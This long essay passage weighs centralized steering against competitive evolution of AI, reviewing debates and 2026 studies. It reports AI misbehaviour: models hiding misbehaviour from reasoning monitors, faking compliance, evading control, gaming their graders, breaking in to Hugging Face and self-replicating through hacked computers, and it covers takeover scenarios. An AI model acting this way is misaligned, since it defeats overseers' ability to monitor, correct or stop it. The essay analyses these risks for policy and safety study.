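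### Stopping new minds before they grow strong

Carlsmith favors limits on at least some kinds of competition but finds them frightening. Besides holding back pure expanders, an authority might have to limit reproduction, space settlement and technical progress. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children at birth because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

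An authority that acts early has to judge minds by what they might do, and even a very accurate test would flag many harmless ones. Suppose that one in a million new minds is a pure expander and that a test is right 99.9 percent of the time. Among a billion new minds, the test will identify 999 of the 1,000 pure expanders, but it will also flag about a million harmless minds, or roughly 1,000 for every pure expander it identifies.

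The harm would depend on what the authority did with the minds that failed the test. If it deleted them all, it would kill about a million innocent people. It could instead store them and run them again when it had a better test, which no earlier government could do with its prisoners. It could also let them live but deny them weapons and spacecraft. Both alternatives would still punish innocent minds.

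Yudkowsky responds to worries about control by describing a worse possibility, that a murderer's digital descendant might own a star and use its power to torture a septillion captive minds where no rescuer could reach them. Any world that successfully prohibits slavery or child abuse already has some way to stop people from doing certain things with their computers. This is a strong argument for some limits everywhere, but it does not show that they must cover people's values or ambitions. Another participant in the discussion suggests that neighbors could detect such crimes by requiring each star's owner to give a verifiable account of how its resources were used.

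Carlsmith also expects an authority with no rivals to have the faults of guilds and monopolies, which protect their members by keeping newcomers out. People living under one set of rules may stop experimenting, and they will have nowhere to look for evidence that another way of living works better. People who call for more control also tend to imagine their favorite version of it, but they may get an incompetent or totalitarian one.

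### Tyranny and checks on power

Some people would prefer almost any competitive future to the risk of permanent tyranny. One reader of *Singletons Rule OK* would accept rival powers and "lots of incidental casualties" to avoid that risk. The reader argued that rivals at least leave room for periods of freedom, whereas a tyrant will sooner or later capture a single authority and use its technology to prevent any revolt. Even a constitution offers little reassurance, since the people who write it would have to be as willing to give up power as George Washington was.

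A reply in the same discussion argued that Lord Acton's warning about power and corruption applies only to humans, because people evolved to exploit power and an AI's designers need not give it the same tendency. This is a reasonable answer for a superintelligence whose builders have succeeded in making it friendly. It helps less with the other two designs, because an incorruptible AI would still enforce whatever corrupt humans told it to.

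Barak, writing in July 2026, opposes rule by AI, even if the AI is benevolent. AI systems become more intelligent as developers give them more computing power, data and energy, so few organizations can afford the best ones. Barak fears power will concentrate by default, either in those organizations or in the AI itself, but thinks people and legislators can still prevent this. In Barak's view, no one should have a monopoly on intelligence, and even an AI with an excellent character can't replace the democratic process.

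Barak, who works on AI safety, accepts that the risks are real. But governments have often used real threats to justify taking away people's freedom. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and the US National Security Agency was dealing with actual terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed its surveillance programs. Barak believes that in hindsight the loss of liberty was not worth it. The United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, which did not require most of its presidents to be saints or geniuses.

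These examples support Barak's view better for human governments than for advanced AI. A country can survive a few undetected spies, but a galaxy might not recover from one undetected pure expander. Checks and balances have worked among people with similar abilities, but may fail if one party becomes far more capable than the rest. Barak is more convincing about the difficulty of reversing centralization. Revolutions that promise freedom often end in authoritarian rule, and Barak doubts that centralized means can lead to a decentralized future. If Barak is right, it matters little that a singleton could in principle dissolve itself.

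### The 2008 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about many of these questions in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson (2008) warned that expecting a war over a technology can start one. If each side thinks the other will accept only total victory, neither will dare to cooperate. Most conflicts in modern societies take place within a system of peace and property, where the winners rarely do the losers much harm. Hanson wanted companies that made emulations to compete in the same way. Governments have wasted a lot of money on technological races that they wrongly thought they had to win.

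Yudkowsky answered that this danger depends on how a technology develops, and described three cases:

- Progress is smooth, so nobody can take over even if everyone keeps their discoveries secret.
- Progress is steeper, so a developer that keeps its discoveries secret can pull ahead of everyone, but not if developers share them.
- Progress comes in sudden jumps, so one discovery can allow its owner to take over the world, however much everyone shared before.

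Expecting a war can cause one only when sharing would have prevented it. Yudkowsky thought that AI would probably develop in sudden jumps. An AI that did not care about humans would take over if it could gain 1,000 units of value by doing so and 10 by trading with them.

In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky used Hanson's own work to explain why a future without a singleton seemed "obviously abhorrent". The universe could be full of happy, safe people, but rivals would waste most of it on weapons and seizing more territory. If AI did not develop in sudden jumps, Yudkowsky would want emulations to set up a constitutional government before their descendants started a race for the stars.

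Hanson conceded that people might well want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but objected to the war that creating one might require. If a group of programmers announces that its AI will take over the world, everyone else has reason to attack the group, even if the group means well and even if its plan could never have worked.

Yudkowsky protested that writing a program isn't an act of war. The programmers would have the AI work out what the whole human species would want after reflection and adopt those values, instead of giving it their own opinions about how to live, much as someone might divide a pie fairly instead of taking it all. Yudkowsky himself hoped that the result would be a superintelligence that gave the world better rules, faded into the background and disappeared when people no longer needed it. Hanson replied that a preference for this procedure is still the programmers'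 preference, and that many people would not be grateful to live under it.

Much of the exchange was about speed. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to predict that an AI could go from insignificance to world domination in about a week, growing roughly 10^20-fold, far faster than anything in economic history. Yudkowsky expected some years of slower progress first and thought even a two-year takeoff would be fast enough for his argument. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for two years before.

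Yudkowsky also asked what Hanson would do with unlimited power. Hanson said he would take it if somebody worse was about to, and would then ask for advice and think very carefully before doing anything. He approved of Yudkowsky's planning for such a situation. His only objection was that people who overestimated its probability would neglect more likely futures. On this point, they disagreed much more about how likely the situation was than about what would be good.

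### Whether descendants should choose their own values

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about values when they discussed the distant future. Hanson sees humanity's inheritance as a long accumulation of innovations, from the machinery of cells to the habits of industrial economies, most of them produced by competition. This inheritance contains values as well as knowledge. He expects our descendants to add to it and change its values, and thinks the present generation should mainly try to avoid disasters. In Yudkowsky's plan, as Hanson describes it, a small team of geniuses designs an AI that throws away most of the inheritance and loves whatever the team told it to love. Yudkowsky rejected this description.

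Yudkowsky asked why a universe run by minds with very different values should contain anything that Hanson values. Hanson gave the example of emulations who are only mildly upset at the prospect of death because many recent copies of them will live on. He could understand their attitude and did not find it terrible. The example makes a small change seem acceptable, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's question about larger ones, such as the loss of consciousness.

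Hanson has since accused people who worry about AI of treating AIs as outsiders because their values are different, even though humanity's biological descendants would by default have different values too. Carlsmith finds some of this criticism implausible but shares the discomfort behind it, because a desire to keep control of the future from AIs can easily become a desire to keep it from other people too.

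In essays since 2024, Hanson has also argued that human culture is drifting in a harmful direction. A few centuries ago, the world had a great many small peasant cultures. They were poor and often faced famine, disease and war, so a community with bad customs might not last long. Today a few large cultures copy one another, wealth and peace protect them from their mistakes, and their customs change quickly. Hanson thinks selection is now too weak to remove harmful changes, and he considers low birth rates a major sign of this.

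This theory gives Hanson another reason to oppose a single world authority, because if the world had only one culture and it went wrong, there would be no rival cultures to outlast it. But the theory also makes Hanson's relaxed attitude to changing values harder to maintain, because it implies that a society's values can change for the worse without anyone choosing to change them. Hanson would prefer more variety and stronger selection to central control. That would make cultures better at surviving, but people who value other things may not consider it an improvement, including some who would rather live in a shrinking free society than in a growing strict one.

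### How good the odds would have to be

A simple calculation can separate disagreements about values from disagreements about odds. Let S be the value of successful steering, F the value of failed steering, C the value of unrestrained competition and p the chance that steering succeeds. Steering is the better choice when

pS + (1 − p)F > C, or p > (C − F)/(S − F).

The values in the following table are invented for illustration.

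| Success | Failure | Competition | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| 100 | −50 | 20 | 47% |
| 100 | −50 | 60 | 73% |
| 100 | −500 | 20 | 87% |
| 100 | −50 | −30 | 13% |
| 50 | −50 | 20 | 70% |

If a failed attempt leaves a world worth nothing, steering needs only a 20 percent chance of success. If it leaves a permanent tyranny worth −50, steering needs about a 47 percent chance. Someone who expects competition to produce fairly good lives, as Hanson does, might value competition at 60 and require 73 percent. Someone whose main fear is that a tyrant would create vast suffering might value failure at −500 and require 87 percent. But if competition would itself cause great suffering, a 13 percent chance could be enough.

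The last row might suit someone who strongly values self-government. To this person, rule by a kind AI that never made a mistake would be worth only half as much as a free society, so the attempt would need a 70 percent chance of success. Barak's essay combines this kind of value judgment with a prediction that concentrated power will be hard to disperse. Evidence about AI or politics could change the prediction and might leave the value judgment unchanged.

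Two people can also agree on every value in the table and still disagree about what to do. If both use the second row, someone who gives steering a 60 percent chance of working should support it, and someone who gives it 30 percent should oppose it. They disagree about facts, such as whether engineers can give an AI the goals they intend and whether a constitution can survive attempts to capture it. The 2008 argument about the speed of AI progress was also a disagreement about facts.

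Being able to correct failures can change the required chance of success considerably. If, in the second row, people notice a quarter of all failures and repair them completely, the average value of an initial failure rises from −50 to −12.5, and the required chance of success falls from 47 percent to 29 percent. If the same amendment procedure also lets somebody ruin one success in ten, the required chance rises back to 33 percent. With these numbers, an imperfect correction procedure is well worth having, but it would not be if it ruined successes much more often.

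Trying to create a world authority could also start a war. If the chance of war is 10 percent and its value is −100, the requirement in the second row rises from 47 percent to 56 percent. Hanson's warning about total war concerns this risk, which a group could reduce by seeking wide agreement before building anything.

All these figures compare steering only with unrestrained competition. If an arrangement between the two were worth 60, a plan for central control would have to be better than that arrangement, and the required chance of success would be 73 percent even for someone who valued unrestrained competition at only 20.

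## Competition within rules, and where AI development stands now

Some arrangements fall between central control and unrestrained competition. Many powers could stay rivals but accept rules about what they compete over. Each rule deals with a different cause of an evolutionary future and needs somebody to enforce it.

### Ownership of unsettled space

Hanson's settlers race because nobody owns the stars ahead of them. If every star had an owner before anyone could reach it, a settler would gain nothing by arriving first. In Wei Dai's toy model of a race for a galaxy, two players waste half its value. By the same formula, ten players would waste 90 percent of it, but they would waste none if they drew lots for the galaxy beforehand.

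*Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), by the philosopher Goldstein and the legal scholar Salib, defends private ownership of space in clear, medium-sized holdings. Goldstein and Salib would even accept "seizers keepers", under which whoever takes a resource first keeps it. Critics fear that a few early settlers would then own nearly everything. Goldstein and Salib reply that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. They argue that trade moves resources to those who value them most, and that an owner who hoards a resource gives others a reason to invent substitutes.

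This is a reasonable answer about who ends up with the stars, at least where trade is quick. It does not help end the race, because "seizers keepers" is already the rule in Hanson's model and is the reason his settlers burn so many resources to get ahead. Ending the race would require governments near Earth to assign titles to the stars before the first launches and stop anyone who did not accept them from leaving. The system would fail if the governments could not agree on a division, or if distant settlers ignored it once nobody could reach them.

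### Limits on copying

A limit on copying digital minds would remove the cause of falling wages. National governments could enforce it by inspecting data centers, but owners might hide copies, and a country without a limit would soon outgrow the others.

A cap on the number of minds also leaves them subject to selection. Suppose a government issues a million permits to run a mind and auctions them again every year. One lineage starts with 1 percent of the permits, and the ratio of its holdings to everyone else's rises by 5 percent a year. After about 94 years it will hold half of all permits, even though the population has not grown. The lineage may outbid the others because it wants nothing except more copies of itself. The government could prevent this by giving each lineage a fixed number of permits that it cannot sell, but then the most productive minds could not multiply even when everyone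 would benefit.

Goldstein and Salib want limits mainly to protect elections. If every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that only do an owner's bidding, since the owner already has a vote. The law could cap the combined vote share of AIs with their own preferences, restrict their reproduction, or require each new AI's political views to differ at random from its maker's. Many of these rules would have to be in a constitution so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them.

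### Bans confined to pure expanders

The narrowest rule would restrain only agents that want growth for its own sake. A coalition of everyone else could enforce this rule, which would stop such agents from taking over the frontier. But any test of an agent's aims will flag many harmless minds, so the coalition might do better to ban conduct instead, such as burning a whole star system to travel slightly faster.

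Expanders might respond by hiding what they do. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how selection acts on families of AI systems that humans judge imperfectly. In the model, weak penalties do not deter AIs from serving themselves, but very strong ones give them more to gain from faking compliance or evading control than from complying. If the same is true of expanders, threatening them with destruction might mostly produce expanders that look harmless.

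Millidge's essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* estimates that a colony in a distant galaxy would need at least thousands of years, and perhaps millions, before rivals could no longer easily displace it, so the ban would also have to block rivals' launches for that long. One power might manage this by cutting its rivals off from most of the Sun's energy, but it could then enforce much more than a narrow ban.

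### Competition policy

National authorities already break up monopolies and block mergers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers competition policy a critical tool against an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to win a geopolitical race. The companies would absorb much of the energy and transport industries and merge with the security services. Their owners would no longer need the population as workers or soldiers, so they would have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income.

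Competition policy could prevent rule by one group, but it does not remove any cause of an evolutionary future and may strengthen one of those causes. In the earlier wage example, two rival clans kept pay a third above running cost, while competition among a thousand clans removed nearly all of that margin. Competition law can also obstruct agreements to slow a race. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Competition policy fails at its own aim if companies capture the regulator or operate across so many countries that no regulator can control them.

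### Whether a rule for everyone is already a singleton

Bostrom lists allocating territory as one of a singleton's powers. An institution that decided who owned each star, and could defeat anyone who disagreed, would come very close to being a singleton even if it did nothing else. A treaty that no member could leave would also come very close. If members could leave, the treaty would not be a singleton, but it would last only while staying was worth more to them than leaving.

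Goldstein and Salib imagine a looser arrangement, in which planets mostly govern themselves and large regions share the basic constitutional rules they need for peaceful relations. The wider the area a set of rules covers, the less it requires. Some planets may not join at all. That does little harm if they are weak or have no empty stars nearby, but an outsider at the frontier could restart the race. To prevent this, the other planets would need a rule that nobody could refuse.

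A rule that reliably binds everyone is therefore a minimal singleton, or nearly one. A liberal who objects to concentrated power but not to universal laws could accept that. The danger is that the singleton would not stay minimal, because an agency strong enough to stop any illegal launch could also blockade a planet whose politics it disliked.

### Durable institutions instead of ideal end states

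Goldstein and Salib think writers on the far future put too much effort into imagining the best outcome and too little into institutions that find better ones. They compare these writers to Marx, who saw that industrial capitalism pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, but wrongly predicted a crisis that would require a new kind of society. Markets and elections produced remedies that nobody had planned, including the welfare state. Voters only had to notice that things were going badly and remove the people in charge, which they could do without knowing the ideal policy.

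Goldstein and Salib compare two hypothetical strategies. In one, a small group with good morals seizes power and has a 20 percent chance of creating a society worth half as much as the best possible future. In the other, markets and democracy are certain to achieve 45 percent of the best future's value. The first strategy achieves only 10 percent on average, so they choose the second. They would choose liberal institutions even if these achieved only 10 percent, as long as nothing else did better.

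They also doubt proposals for a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend centuries deciding what it values before settling the stars. An economy growing at 3 percent a year becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years. A society that wanted to finish reflecting before such a change would have to prevent even modest growth. They also point out that the usual argument about lock-in assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, and elections and the separation of powers exist partly to prevent one.

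The weakest part of their case concerns preferences. The economic theorems they rely on show that in ideal markets, no one can be made better off by their own preferences without making someone else worse off by theirs. The theorems take those preferences as given. If competition replaced minds that enjoy friendship with minds that want only to work, markets would serve the new minds just as efficiently, and those minds would also cast the votes. Goldstein and Salib accept that locked-in values are more worrying if welfare depends on things such as pleasure or friendship rather than on satisfied preferences. The same is true of values that drift. Liberal institutions therefore protect better against a tyrant than against selection that slowly changes the electorate.

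### One dominant AI or many

Rules among rivals matter only if there are still rivals after advanced AI arrives. Millidge argues that one AI will dominate if it can turn a short lead into an overwhelming one before the others catch up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and every AI's abilities double every three months. The leader is then four times as capable as each rival, and five rivals together can outmatch it if their abilities add up. If abilities doubled every week, the same lead would make the leader about 67 million times as capable as each rival, which is too far ahead for any alliance to match.

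Millidge leans toward expecting a world of many AIs rather than one dominant AI. Developers have needed exponentially growing resources to achieve steady gains, chips and power plants take months or years to build, and weaker AIs have good reason to ally against the strongest. But one AI could still come to dominate. A cyberattack might cripple rival projects, and an AI the size of a large company would not suffer from office politics, so it might keep benefiting from growth well beyond the size at which a human organization would stop.

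Later evidence makes slow progress a less reliable reason to expect many AIs. In November 2026 the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An Anthropic co-founder said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

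The great advantage of having many AIs is that people can learn from mistakes, whereas a single dominant AI would offer only one attempt. Millidge thinks researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to make GPT-4 behave well if they had never seen it or its predecessors. After a few years of trial and error on earlier systems, developers found methods that worked reasonably well. If there are many AIs and defenses are about as strong as attacks, a few hostile AIs might do no more damage than criminals do in a stable society.

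The main disadvantage is value erosion, the political scientist Allan Dafoe's term for a lasting loss of value that happens because competition rewards something else. AIs that spent resources on helping humans might grow more slowly than AIs that did not. The values of AIs that kept learning from one another might also drift, and nearly any random change would take them further from human values. Millidge notes that safety defenses that keep a hostile AI from taking over also keep a friendly AI from disarming hostile ones, which makes a world of many competing AIs more likely.

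### How far selection already shapes AI

In 2023, Hendrycks argued that rivalry between companies and between armed forces would favor AI that serves itself. A company might check every advertisement its AI writes for the first year, find no mistakes, and from then on just ask for a new campaign without checking the results. Later it might give the AI a bank account and the power to hire staff, because companies that insist on human approval are slower and have higher costs. The AIs best at gaining influence would spread, even if nobody intended this, and one careful developer could not prevent it while careless ones supplied the market.

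In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that selection need not produce selfishness. People bred wolves into dogs by letting the docile ones reproduce, and customers may likewise choose obedient AI. Developers also borrow improvements from one another and redesign whole systems at once, which makes AI development less like natural evolution, where small changes accumulate within separate lines of descent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that today's AI is under pressure to please its users, even slavishly, and not to dominate them.

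An AI model that pleases people may still be unsafe. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalized models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of giving it up. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), competition within a group of agents can also reward those that skip safety checks, even if every agent is adequately safe when tested alone.

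In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned about evolving AI in *Evolvable AI*, which also distinguishes AI that people breed from AI that evolves in an open ecosystem. In a later exchange, they argued that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI by its outward behavior. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* in July 2026 that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but dogs could not study their breeders' tests and learn to pass them. The two sides agree on the greatest danger, since Boudry also supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves.

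Lo and Zhao offer a way to think about how long breeding might keep working. Copies of one AI share software and hardware, so one fault can disable them all. If people then restore the copies that have been helpful, helpfulness works like insurance. A helpful family of AIs grows more slowly in normal times but survives a failure.

Suppose that in four periods out of five, a helpful copy leaves 1.5 copies and a self-serving one leaves 2. In the fifth, everything fails. People restore every helpful copy, but only some of the self-serving ones return.

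| Share of copies that are helpful | Growth over five periods if 10% of self-serving copies return | Growth over five periods if 50% return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6-fold | 8-fold |
| 71% | 5.4-fold | 6.3-fold |
| All | 5.1-fold | 5.1-fold |

A family does best with about 71 percent helpful copies when its self-serving copies rarely recover, but with none once half of the self-serving copies can recover without human help. Lo and Zhao find a similar threshold in their model. They also find that people may stop making the effort to reward helpful AI because everyone shares the benefit, and that good behavior established through control can fade after the control ends. The model doesn't predict when this would happen, but it explains why AI that depends on people today may not stay friendly once it can manage without them.

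### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control while AI remained obedient. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that demand for human labor will collapse once AI is better at most tasks, and that governments funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to represent their citizens. Even if those taxes keep people fed, it argues, markets will increasingly serve AI-driven activity because AI will make more of the decisions. This would be an evolutionary future if almost nobody would have chosen it.

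Goldstein and Salib answer that voters who lose their jobs will demand a share of the wealth, and that people who receive it will remain the economy's main customers. They also reject the comparison with oil states that ignore their citizens. In the typical Gulf state, the government owns the oil and needs only a few people to extract it and sell it abroad. If private citizens own the AI, though, the government still needs their cooperation to collect taxes. Norway also has a responsive government despite its great oil wealth.

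The reply is persuasive for a country that is already democratic and where many people own AI, but much less so for Carvalho's scenario, in which a few companies merge with the state. Goldstein and Salib recognize that politics might look very different if a government owned the one dominant AI. Both arguments are predictions, so neither is strong evidence for either future.

### A few developers instead of an open contest

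Very few organizations in 2026 can afford to train a leading AI model, and smaller developers often copy the leaders' methods or train on their models' output. This differs from the extreme version of the competitive picture, in which minds of every possible kind compete and the most ruthless win. The first AI to surpass people at everything will therefore probably descend from today's commercial models. Its aims will come from its developers' training, including any mistakes in it.

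In September 2026, the commentator Alberto Romero judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated the frontier of AI. The list of frontier developers is still short if it includes Google DeepMind and the leading Chinese developers. This concentration is weak evidence for a steered future. A few developers can reach an agreement more easily than thousands can, but two companies can compete as hard as twenty, and a very small group could also steer for its own benefit. The agents that run on these models are also far more varied than the models, since anyone can give an agent new instructions and tools.

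### Agents that copy themselves or acquire resources

If AI agents could survive and multiply without human help, people would no longer decide which ones reproduced. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares two studies from 2025 that reached opposite conclusions about how close AI was to doing this. Neither study showed an AI that could keep copying itself while finding resources and avoiding detection.

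*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the security lab Palisade Research, describes agents that broke into computers and installed working copies of themselves, which then broke into other computers. The success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. However, the computers had weak defenses, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark describes another 2026 prototype that ran on the computing power of the machines it took over, so no company could stop it by closing an account. These results are only weak evidence of an evolutionary future, because both experiments took place under test conditions.

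An agent that wanted to survive legally would need an income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that pay for themselves as a near-term possibility, but finds that today's agents typically depend on computing power that a human operator provides. This dependence favors steering for now, because the operator can turn the agent off.

Agents have also caused harm outside the laboratory. During an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Lo and Zhao report that about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's president discussed the incident in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*. The incident shows that large groups of agents can take resources nobody gave them. But selection also requires such agents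 to leave more descendants than others, and nothing suggests that these did.

METR concluded that agents from February and March 2026 could not have kept a large unauthorized operation running if their company had made a serious effort to stop it. But it expected such operations to become harder to stop in the following months, according to Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026). The finding was modest evidence that people could still steer AI development, and it weakens with each new generation of models.

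### Attempts to slow the race

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their statement said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. The pressure resembles the mechanism behind an evolutionary future, but the signatories want to escape it. They are in a wasteful race, which is easier to end than a conflict with pure expanders.

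Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside AI companies, then adds coordination among democratic countries and later with China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. But Romero reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Agreement among companies is evidence for a steered future, but the governments' refusal is stronger evidence against one, because only governments can bind companies that do not want to join.

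Some monitoring has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic is working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. The US government has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These are small moves toward steering, because an agreement to limit AI would need this kind of inspection and communication, but they don't limit AI yet. Amodei now proposes a law with speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

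METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace shows how hard it is for a company to slow down alone, even when its head, Dario Amodei, wants everyone to slow down. The finding is weak evidence about the plan, because Amodei published the September essay while METR was still doing its assessment.

Amodei also hopes that competition can reward caution. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and those companies often become more interested in adopting it. Like Bostrom's taxes and subsidies, this "race to the top" changes which behavior succeeds, but it depends on recruits and customers continuing to care about responsible practices. Amodei admits that it works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz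 objects that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to set an example, which leads its rivals to race too. He argues that a company in second place could also set an example.
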